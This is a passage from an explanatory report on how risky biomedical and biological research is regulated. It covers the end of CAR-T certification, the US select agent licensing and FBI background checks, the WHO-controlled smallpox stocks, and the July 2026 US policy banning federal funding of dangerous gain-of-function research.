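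The FDA kept the boxed warning, its most prominent kind, along with routine reporting of side effects and the long-term studies. Kymriah's study must follow at least 1,000 patients for 15 years to see whether the treatment causes new cancers, and Novartis's final report is due in December 2038. The FDA could end certification before knowing the answer because certification did nothing about that risk. Certified hospitals had to stock tocilizumab, which does not help with a tumour that appears ten years later.

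### Why the evidence could settle the question

The side effects that worried the FDA were common, and most appeared within days, while doctors were already monitoring the patient. A few hundred cases were enough to show a pattern, and by 2025 hospitals had treated tens of thousands of people. Doctors also got better at managing the side effects. Locke says severe toxicity became less common mainly because doctors began giving immunosuppressive drugs earlier.

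The law also helped, because it let the FDA change or end a REMS that was no longer necessary and made the burden on the health system a reason for doing so. The 2017 approval letter had already required Novartis to assess regularly whether the programme was meeting its goals. Hospitals did much of the paperwork, so they had a strong motive to argue for removal. Their conclusion should be treated with some caution for that reason, although it is hard to see who else could have judged whether hospitals were ready.

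Rules against a pathogen's escape or misuse rarely produce evidence of this kind. If a laboratory has no serious accident in ten years, its precautions may have worked, or there may have been no accident to prevent.

Ending certification did not open CAR-T to every hospital. According to Avalere Health's *FDA Eliminates CAR-T REMS Requirements, Ushering in a New Era*, most national commercial insurers that maintain specialist networks for these therapies require accreditation by the Foundation for the Accreditation of Cellular Therapy (FACT). A hospital without FACT accreditation may now be free to give the treatment but unable to get some insurers to pay for it. The CLL Society, a leukaemia patients' group, expected the change to have little immediate effect because the cost, complexity and shortage of sites remained (*FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL*, 2025). AJMC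 (2026) reported that by June 2026 there was a push to offer CAR-T in community practices and outpatient clinics.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

When the European Union authorized Kymriah in 2018, it required Novartis to qualify hospitals before supplying them. Many European centres hold accreditation from JACIE, FACT's European counterpart, which inspects a hospital's whole transplant and cell therapy programme rather than its handling of one product. National health services add their own controls. In Spain, a national expert group receives requests for individual patients. In England, the National Health Service decides which hospitals it will pay to provide CAR-T. *Improving access to chimeric antigen receptor T-cells* counted 11 centres in the UK and more than 40 in Japan.

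Each type of gatekeeper has its own bias. A manufacturer knows its product best but earns more as more hospitals offer it. An accreditor can replace several overlapping audits with one, but its standards may favour large, established programmes. A health service can place centres where patients need them, but it also has a budget to protect. European professional guidance has been more cautious than the new US labels. It calls for at least 14 days in hospital after the infusion, according to *Recognition and management of early complications in CAR-T cell therapy*, although many centres now send lower-risk patients home sooner.

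### A gene-editing treatment for one infant

Regulators loosened the CAR-T rules because thousands of patients had received the same few products. They cannot wait for that many patients when a treatment suits only one person. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme that helps the liver remove ammonia. Jesse Gelsinger's disorder affected the same chemical pathway. About half of babies with severe CPS1 deficiency die in early infancy.

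Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Kiran Musunuru at the University of Pennsylvania led a team that designed a gene editor to correct one of KJ's mutations. They tested it in cells and animals, and the FDA approved its use in KJ alone a week after receiving the application. KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025, about six months after the team began work. Fatty particles carried the editor to his liver, so this was somatic treatment. He could later eat more protein and take less medication. His doctors did not call him cured, and they did not risk a liver biopsy to learn how many cells the treatment had corrected.

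In this case, the FDA and an ethics board allowed one hospital to give one product to one child only. Such case-by-case permission works for an emergency, but repeating it for every family with a rare mutation would be slow and expensive.

In November 2025 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior FDA officials, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for treatments tailored to individual patients. Developers would have to identify the specific biological cause of a disease, aim the treatment at that cause, and show that it had hit its target. To judge whether a patient had improved without using an untreated control group, they would also need good records of how the disease normally progresses. If the treatment succeeded in several consecutive patients, each given a tailored version, the FDA could license the underlying approach. The developer would then have to keep collecting data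 on unintended edits, how long the benefits lasted, and children's development.

The pathway is attractive because evidence from treating one mutation would count towards the next. But a small change to the editor can alter which other parts of the genome it cuts or rewrites, so a good result in five children is only partial reassurance about the sixth. Follow-up after approval also becomes much more important, because so few people will have had the treatment beforehand.

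### Clinics beyond the FDA's reach

Some patients go to places where these rules do not apply. Martin Cline treated patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, and clinics have since begun selling treatment abroad. In 2015 Elizabeth Parrish, head of the US company BioViva, travelled to Colombia to receive two experimental gene therapies that she hoped would slow ageing. More recently the company Minicircle has sold injections of a gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, for about $25,000 in Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. The FDA has not approved the treatment. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional, but Próspera has continued to operate.

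Supporters say that adults should be free to take risks with their own bodies, and that regulators are too slow for people who are ageing or dying. The argument is stronger for a dying patient with no approved treatment than for a healthy customer who wants more muscle. It also depends on customers knowing the risks, which is difficult when their main source of information may be the seller.

Going abroad for treatment is an option mostly for people with money, and it is easier for some treatments than others. An injection takes minutes, whereas CAR-T needs a factory and perhaps an intensive care unit. A US regulator can warn travellers and act against a company that markets or ships an unapproved product in the US, but it cannot inspect a clinic in Honduras. If a customer falls ill after flying back, the local doctor may not know what the clinic injected, and the clinic may never hear of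 the illness. The FDA relaxed its CAR-T rules after years of mandatory reports from hospitals. Offshore clinics do not have to report to the FDA, so even a large number of customers may add little to what is known about safety.

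## Licences for laboratories and background checks for staff

Until 2001, no US law stopped an ordinary citizen from keeping plague bacteria at home, so long as they did not intend to use them as a weapon. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, using the letterhead of a fictitious laboratory. The American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes, shipped the vials but grew suspicious when he telephoned to complain about slow delivery, and it alerted CDC. Investigators found the vials unopened in his car. Because owning the bacteria was not a crime, prosecutors charged him with fraud for how he had ordered them, and he received probation.

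Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with CDC. A laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to register, so when someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, the government had no complete record of who held the bacterium.

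Congress closed this gap in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents. A 2002 law extended the registration requirement from transfer to possession and use, and required FBI checks on everyone with access. The Federal Select Agent Program has enforced these rules since 2003. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, they apply equally to privately funded companies and federally funded universities.

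### How an agent gets on the list

CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten livestock or crops. The two agencies share responsibility for "overlap" agents such as anthrax, which threaten both people and animals.

The law requires officials to weigh how much harm an agent does, how it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. They must review the list every two years. For the agricultural list, APHIS (2024) convenes working groups from several agencies to apply five criteria set by Congress. A revision can take much longer than the two years the law allows between reviews. APHIS published the first notice for the latest completed revision in March 2020, and the changes took effect in January 2025.

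That revision removed five agents from the list. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), three of them were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and cause a long-lasting fever in people. Laboratories had registered with CDC for these three more often than for any other agent. When APHIS announced the change, it argued that removing the regulatory barriers would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

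The list also covers genetically modified versions of its agents, and DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. It exempts agents in their natural surroundings, so a farmer does not need a licence for anthrax spores in a field. It also exempts small quantities of toxins, although anyone supplying them must document who the recipient is and why the recipient needs them.

Diagnostic laboratories have their own exemption, because a hospital cannot know in advance which patient has plague. A laboratory that identifies a listed agent in a sample must report it and usually has seven days to destroy the material or send it to a registered laboratory.

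### Registration and the responsible official

A laboratory applies to CDC or APHIS, depending on the agent, and can choose either for an overlap agent. The application lists the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they plan to do. Inspectors then visit to check that the laboratory matches the application.

Under eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the regulations, the resulting certificate covers only one site, named agents and specific activities, and it lasts for at most three years. A laboratory that wants to use another room or start a new line of research must get an amendment first. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments, more than half of which were changes to existing research objectives.

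The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024, according to its annual report for that year, the latest available. Universities made up 36% of them, state and local government bodies 29% and companies 17%. The total rose by four during the year but has mostly fallen since 2015. Two of the 15 applications under review in 2024 had been pending since 2019. The programme approved one and the other applicant withdrew, though the applicants themselves may have caused some of the delay.

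Each institution must appoint a responsible official with the authority to make staff comply. The official must be physically present at the site and have every registered room inspected at least once a year. If the official leaves, the institution must tell the regulators immediately, and it can keep using its agents only if it appoints a replacement whom the FBI has checked and the regulators have approved. Most institutions would find this difficult at short notice, so the rules let them name alternates in advance.

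### What the FBI checks

A person may have access to a select agent only after the FBI has carried out a security risk assessment of them and CDC or APHIS has approved them. Under the rules, anyone able to get hold of the agent has access, even if they never touch it. A cleaner or repair technician without approval must therefore have an approved escort wherever they could reach a select agent.

A new applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The bureau's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person" under the 2001 law. The category includes:

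- people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people who are in the US unlawfully
- most temporary visitors from countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism.

Officials may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts for up to three years.

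In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four appealed, and all four lost. By the end of the year 8,902 people held approvals.

The small number of refusals is hard to interpret. People who expect to fail may never apply, in which case the check keeps out more people than the figure suggests. But the check only searches existing records, so a scientist with a clean history and a new grievance would pass.

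### Security plans, inventories and transfers

A registered laboratory writes a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan, then reviews and rehearses all three every year. The security plan is based on a risk assessment of the site. It must provide for locked freezers, checks on suspicious packages, protection of computer systems and a ban on sharing keycards or passwords. The incident response plan covers theft, accidental release, bomb threats, workplace violence, storms and power cuts.

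The laboratory keeps an inventory of every agent in long-term storage, including who removed a container and when they returned it. It must carry out a full audit when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. The inventory records quantities for toxins but mostly counts containers for bacteria and viruses, so an auditor might not notice that someone has grown an extra vial.

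A supplier who received the 1995 plague order today would need permission from CDC or APHIS before shipping, and the recipient would need a registration covering plague. The permission expires after 30 days. An approved person must pack the shipment. The recipient must confirm its arrival within two business days and alert the regulators if it is more than 48 hours late. In 2024 the programme approved 231 transfers, and laboratories completed 188.

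### Loss reports, inspections and penalties

A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately to the programme and to law enforcement, even if it later finds the material, and file a written report within seven days. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight cases to poor record-keeping, such as using up a vial without updating the inventory.

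Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a term that includes needle injuries and spills that expose a worker. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of these reports, and for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Many such exposures happen when technicians handle a patient's sample on an open bench before they know what is in it. Licensing can do little to prevent them, since the laboratory learns that it has a select agent only when the test result comes back.

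Inspectors may arrive unannounced and copy any relevant record. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, according to its summary of those reports. Inspectors tell the laboratory about dangerous problems straight away.

An institution with deep-rooted failings can agree to a corrective action plan, under which the programme gives technical help and monitors progress. Otherwise it normally has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or loss of its registration. The health department's inspector general can also impose fines, which Congress capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustments for inflation. Possessing a select agent without registration can bring up to five years in prison, and a restricted person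 who possesses one faces up to ten. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one institution for investigation over its inventory records.

### Tier 1

The original rules made few distinctions between agents, and they relied on a records check that a trusted employee could pass. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters. Two years later President Obama ordered the agencies to designate a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. His order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) also noted concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. The top tier allowed regulators to require more security for the most dangerous agents without requiring it for all.

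HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) and a parallel agricultural regulation introduced the new rules. Tier 1 includes the agents that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, along with the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation, was added in January 2025. Just over half of the registered institutions (119 of 230) had permission to hold at least one Tier 1 agent in 2024.

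The main addition is that employers must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, and must keep assessing them afterwards. Staff have to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. This could catch a change in behaviour that would not show up in the FBI's records. It also means that scientists have to report people they work with every day, and that an employer has to judge someone whose research it may badly need.

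The physical requirements also increase with the danger of the agent.

| | Most select agents | Tier 1 | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | FBI check | Also the employer's initial and continuing assessments | Also a Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Barriers | Locked storage, away from public areas | At least three barriers and an intrusion alarm | At least four barriers, including a perimeter fence |
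| Response | Written incident plan | Guards or police within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until they arrive | Trained guards on site at all times |

### Experiments that need separate approval

Even a registered laboratory needs specific permission for three types of experiment. The first makes a select agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The second creates DNA that carries the genes for a listed toxin potent enough to meet the lethality threshold in the NIH Guidelines. The third, which HHS added in November 2021, adds virulence genes from the original SARS virus to the virus that causes COVID-19, or the reverse.

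The programme received two such requests in 2024, both for modified versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both. But it does refuse some requests. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the programme had prevented about ten experiments by late 2021.

Under the COVID-19 rule, HHS listed a combination that it considered much more dangerous than the ordinary virus. The ordinary virus is not a select agent, and listing it would have made no sense when millions of people were carrying it. HHS could list the combination only because officials had thought of it. A newly engineered virus with no listed ancestor could be just as dangerous and require no select agent licence.

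### Canada's wider licence

Canada deals with this problem by licensing according to risk. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, covers the pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4 named in its schedules, and any unnamed microbe that meets the definition of one of those groups. A laboratory that engineers a new and dangerous virus therefore needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada even if the virus is unlisted. The Act also covers natural pathogens that the US programme leaves out, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.

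In Canada, licence applicants planning research must explain how they will identify and control risks, including any dual-use potential, from project design to the release of results. Canada also keeps a short list of "security sensitive biological agents", and people who work with these unescorted need a government security clearance. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour this combination of a list for known dangers and a risk assessment for the rest.

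The US list is clear, which is an advantage when a mistake could lead to prison. Inspectors can also check a laboratory against standard requirements without predicting how an experiment will turn out. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think such checklists work well where people understand both the hazard and the precautions. Like Pannu and colleagues, they object that a list misses pathogens nobody has made yet, which they consider the greatest danger. They found several proposals to make the US programme more risk-based, but the government had adopted none of them, and they could not establish why.

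A list can also cover too much, as it did with *Brucella* if APHIS is right that the listing held back research. An error can last for years when a review due every two years takes nearly five.

Canada's approach has its own drawbacks. Ordinary *Salmonella* belongs to risk group 2, so many routine laboratories need a licence, and the agency has to spread its attention over all of them. Researchers also make the first judgement about their project's dual-use potential, and they may fail to foresee the result, as the mousepox team did. Even so, a duty to ask seems better than a default exemption for engineered pathogens.

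### Smallpox virus

The more severe form of smallpox killed roughly three in ten people who caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died after catching the virus, which investigators traced to a laboratory in her building. Vaccination had ended natural transmission, so laboratories were now the only known source of the disease, and countries were about to stop vaccinating.

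Dozens of laboratories held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. WHO asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or transfer them to one of a few approved centres, and by 1984 only CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow still had declared stocks. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to Vector, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk in Siberia. The Cold War was as much a reason for having two sites as science was, since neither superpower was likely to let the other have the only stock.

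A scientist at either laboratory who wants to use live variola virus must submit a proposal to WHO. Its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research considers whether the work is essential for public health and whether another method would do. WHO then decides whether to authorize it. Outside biosafety experts inspect both sites, normally every two years, and WHO publishes their reports. WHO also says that no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

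WHO's authority over smallpox virus rests on resolutions passed by its member states in the World Health Assembly and on the cooperation of the US and Russian governments. WHO cannot seize a vial or punish a laboratory, so enforcement depends on national law. In the US, unauthorized possession of the virus carries a minimum of 25 years in prison.

These controls work only for stocks that somebody knows about. In July 2014 staff clearing out a storage room at NIH's campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. CDC found live virus in two of them. Smaller finds still occur. In 2024 the programme told the FBI about two discoveries of select agents that were outside registered space or missing from an inventory. HHS (2024) proposed a specific rule on discovered agents, but it had not appeared in the regulations by August 2026.

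WHO's advisers first planned to destroy the official stocks of smallpox virus by the end of 1993, once scientists had sequenced its genome. The date was pushed back to 1995, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly chose June 1999. Weeks before that deadline, it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest to allow research on drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. In 2002 it postponed destruction again without setting a new date. It reconsidered the question in 2011, 2014 and 2019, and left the stocks in place each time.

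Supporters of destroying the known smallpox stocks argue that an escape from one of the two laboratories that hold them would be far worse than the loss of any remaining research. Many of these supporters come from countries that suffered smallpox within living memory and have no say in how the laboratories operate. The US and Russia reply that a hidden stock may exist, and that a drug for a disease with no patients has to be tested against the live virus.

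The case for keeping the smallpox virus has weakened as the research has succeeded. By 2014 most of WHO's advisers thought that work on vaccines and diagnostic tests no longer required live virus, leaving antiviral drugs as the main reason to keep it. The FDA approved one such drug in 2018 and another in 2021. But destroying the vials in Atlanta and Siberia would no longer ensure that smallpox was gone for good, because in 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered from a company.

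## Funding limits and case-by-case review for gain-of-function research

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous virus, but they leave most decisions about experiments to the laboratory and its funder. In 2011 two experienced NIH-funded teams did experiments that many scientists thought nobody should have approved. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison were studying H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but very rarely spread between people. They wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Each team produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which virologists use because flu affects them much as it affects people.

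A virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived. Still, if either virus could spread among people and was even a fraction as deadly as the natural virus, an escape might have started a pandemic.

Supporters argued that the work proved the threat was real and told surveillance teams which genetic changes to look for. Scientists did look for such changes when H5N1 spread through US dairy herds from 2024. Critics replied that few countries sequence enough samples quickly enough to act on a warning, and that a wild virus might adapt in some other way. (A dispute over whether journals should publish the full papers ran alongside this one.)

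In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, limited to work on H5N1 transmission, and eventually extended it to a year. They stopped after the main results were in, whereas Paul Berg's group had called for a pause in 1974 before anyone did the experiments that worried them.

### Five changes of policy in thirteen years

The US government issued its first policy on such research in March 2012. It required agencies to check the projects they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins for seven kinds of worrying result, such as making an agent spread more easily. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for the first check. Neither policy covered dangerous experiments on microbes outside the list.

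In the summer of 2014, CDC laboratories mishandled anthrax bacteria and H5N1, and NIH found forgotten smallpox vials. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. The pause halted about 20 NIH projects, but NIH later exempted roughly half of them. Some of the exempted projects adapted the MERS virus to mice, because ordinary mice do not get MERS and researchers needed an animal for testing vaccines and drugs.

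NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for grants to make viruses more dangerous (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). A health department committee would weigh the risks and benefits of projects expected to create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens, but it saw only the projects that funding staff referred to it. It seems to have reviewed no more than four over the next six years.

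Such projects may have been rare, but staff may also have read the definition narrowly. They did not refer for review the bat coronavirus research that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a US non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. In one experiment there, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original, and NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. NIH also said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. That virus's origin is still disputed, but the case made US funding of foreign laboratories a political issue.

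In May 2024 the government combined the earlier systems into one policy and extended it to all select agents and many other pathogens. Agencies were due to start applying it on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research until they had done so. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued that June, set out how the agency would end or suspend such projects. NIH halted dozens of studies that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The replacement policy came out more than ten months late.

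### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy, which the U.S. government dated July 20, 2026 and published eight days later, prohibits federal funding of DGOF research. A project falls under the ban if it meets two tests. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective
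3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other countermeasures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable or better able to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second test is whether the research could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The definition covers serious damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Damage from the spread of dangerous information can also count.

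Without the second test, the ban would cover much ordinary biology. Adapting a human virus to mice, for example, changes which species it can infect. The policy also defines biological agents to include microbes that harm any living organism, which presumably covers the viruses that attack bacteria, which some doctors use to treat stubborn infections. Work on either might easily meet the first test without endangering society. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on how officials interpret the word "could" in the second test.

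The list of outcomes comes almost unchanged from the 2025 order, as reproduced in NIH's *Implementation Update*. One change is to the sixth outcome, which concerned only human populations in the order but also includes animals and plants in the policy. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, traces most of the list to the National Academies' 2004 Fink report. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he reads the ban as covering both the ferret experiments and any new attempt to recreate the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists first rebuilt in 2005.

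A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first outcome. The proteins of all known life are made from "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror organism would be made of the reverse forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape immune defences and natural predators, and so spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

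Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade. That probably made this the easiest part of the policy to write, since no laboratory had to give up an existing programme and no patient was waiting for the result. The policy also shows that officials can restrict a type of organism before it exists if scientists warn them early enough.

### Research that might turn out to be dangerous

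Projects close to the prohibited category may still get federal money. The policy calls them "potential DGOF" research, meaning work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and do serious damage to society. The glossary sets the threshold at a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by scientists with relevant expertise, which excludes results they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

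| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Allowed if an independent review concludes that it is not DGOF research |
| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or done outside the US by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Research that could threaten public health, safety or security, in another country whose oversight is inadequate | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's own oversight |

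A researcher with a potential DGOF project must change the experiment so that it does not become DGOF research, and must describe those changes in a required plan, along with safeguards such as restricted entry and computer security. Under the 2017 framework, the health department could approve creating an enhanced pathogen if it thought the benefits justified the risks. The new policy rules that out in principle, although reviewers are told in a footnote to weigh the possible benefits of research that contributes to vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures.

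Many cases will depend on the difference between a "substantial risk", which leads to a ban, and a "non-trivial likelihood", which leads to a review, but the policy does not quantify either.

### Limits on research abroad

The restrictions on foreign research cover more than gain-of-function experiments. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, even a study of wheat disease. They also may not fund work elsewhere outside the US by an institution or person on the government's list. This ban doesn't cover a listed scientist working in a US laboratory, though other research security rules may apply. The 2025 order gave China as an example of a country of concern, and three departments and the Director of National Intelligence were to draw up the full list by November 17, 2026.

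For research in other countries, the funding agency must use a risk-based method to check that the institution meets US biosafety and biosecurity standards. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology described the policy as a step towards getting the rest of the world to meet those standards, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

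Cutting off US funding may stop risky research abroad where that money is hard to replace. A laboratory with another sponsor can carry on, and the US would then lose the right to inspect its records or demand changes. The cuts would also weaken early warning of new diseases, because some appear first in countries with few well-equipped laboratories.

### How a proposal would move through the system

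Suppose a virologist at a US university wants an NIH grant to find out how easily a bird virus could adapt to pigs. The answer might help farmers and vaccine makers prepare, but the research could produce a virus that infects a new species, which is the fifth outcome on the list.

Before applying, the virologist must decide whether her project meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to that decision in writing. She concludes that it might be potential DGOF research. She then prepares a first analysis of risks and benefits with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest in the project. The government encourages but does not require universities to add local residents and members of the institutional biosafety committee. Her application must name the key staff and any foreign partners. A designated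 university official certifies under penalty of law that the application is accurate.

NIH checks the applicant's attestation and can overrule her if she has missed a risk. If NIH is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. She might propose to drop the experiments with live virus and instead study separate parts of the virus that cannot cause an infection.

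The file then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government. Its members are to include government officials and experts in subjects such as microbiology, veterinary medicine, law enforcement and ethics. Because officials sit on it, the board is independent of the project but not of the government. Intelligence and defence agencies can give it information that a university committee would not see.

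The board should send NIH a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", not counting the time the virologist and her university spend preparing the file. Agency heads can request a faster review, normally completed within 30 days, during a declared health or farming emergency or when the research is critical to national security. They can do so only if the possible benefits exceed the risks.

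If NIH awards the grant, the virologist must follow the approved plan, and NIH must approve any changes to it. At least once a year, the university's committee checks that she is following the plan and that the safeguards still make sense.

In the second year, tests unexpectedly suggest that an altered virus can spread between animals. If the work may now meet the definition of DGOF research, the virologist must stop at once and notify the university's committee, its designated official and NIH within 24 hours. In the Australian mousepox case, where the result was also unforeseen, this rule would at least have brought in other people before the team continued.

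If she fails to recognize or report the problem, the government can cancel her grant and bar her from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It may also treat her violation as the university's, which could put every federal life sciences grant there at risk. New awards will state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, a phrase from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for money.

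The health department had already used a five-year ban in January 2025, when it barred EcoHealth Alliance and its former president from federal funding. But a researcher who fails to recognize an unexpected danger could face a penalty for an honest mistake, and the policy does not explain how agencies should distinguish honest mistakes from carelessness.

The system also tries to correct the main weakness of the 2017 framework, in which funding staff controlled what the reviewers saw. Agencies must now pass researchers' attestations to the review body and the White House budget office. The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which a researcher reported no concern. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed. Outsiders should therefore learn how often it meets and how often it objects, which was hard to find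 out under the 2017 framework.

### Designs on a computer

If the virologist only used software to predict how the virus might change, the prohibition would not cover her project. The U.S. government allows purely computational research, including developing models that design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make or modify an agent based on the results.

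The distinction is sensible in one respect, because a computer file cannot infect anyone. Rules on software could also delay a large amount of harmless work. The Trump administration wants more of that work and launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

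But a file is easier to copy than a virus, and a researcher could design something dangerous, publish it without a DGOF review, and leave someone else to build it. The builder would be covered only if they wanted federal funding or worked at an institution that receives it, although they might still have to get past a DNA supplier's checks. The exemption also fits awkwardly with the definition of societal harm, which includes dangerous information. Information that could count against a project if it came from a laboratory experiment apparently doesn't count if it comes from a computer model.

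The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the group has no stated power to stop a project. The policy is due for review at least every four years, which is a long time given how quickly AI develops.

### Work without federal money

The rules for privately funded research depend on where it takes place. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must assess all its life sciences research, including projects funded by a foundation or a company. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any DGOF or potential DGOF research that others are paying for. The government "strongly encourages" the university to prevent and stop the DGOF research, but the prohibition covers only federal money. On a literal reading, a university could let a foundation pay for an experiment that NIH is barred from funding, as long as it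 reported the work.

A company with no federal funding does not have to report. The government warns that ignoring the standards may affect a company's chances of getting federal grants or contracts later. That could worry a start-up that hopes for a defence contract, but it would hardly matter to a firm that never wants public money. The select agent rules would still apply if the company used a listed pathogen.

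Officials acknowledge that stopping all US DGOF research would take new legislation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the 2025 order called separately for a strategy on research without federal funding. The strategy was due within 180 days, by November 2025, but the July 2026 policy promises only that a working group will explore the options.

The size of this gap is hard to know because nobody has to count privately funded experiments. Work at the highest containment levels is expensive, and governments pay for much of it. A rule for universities probably covers most of the relevant US research today, but it would not cover a wealthy private group that wanted to hide its work.

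### Broad definitions and the complaint of vagueness

Nextgov reported that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya set out three principles for the policy in *The Wall Street Journal*: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and those who fail to evaluate and report risks must be held accountable. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the policy the government's first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

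Supporters of the policy regard its breadth as deliberate. Wain-Hobson shares the usual objection to lists, so he praises the case-by-case review of uncertain projects. Under the 2012 policy, a scientist could avoid review by choosing a microbe that was not on the list. He also welcomes making the lead scientist responsible. A virologist usually understands a proposed experiment better than an official does.

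The law firm Butler Snow warned institutions in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* that the rules could reach research on any biological agent, and advised them to start preparing before the guidance came out. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make it less clear what the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

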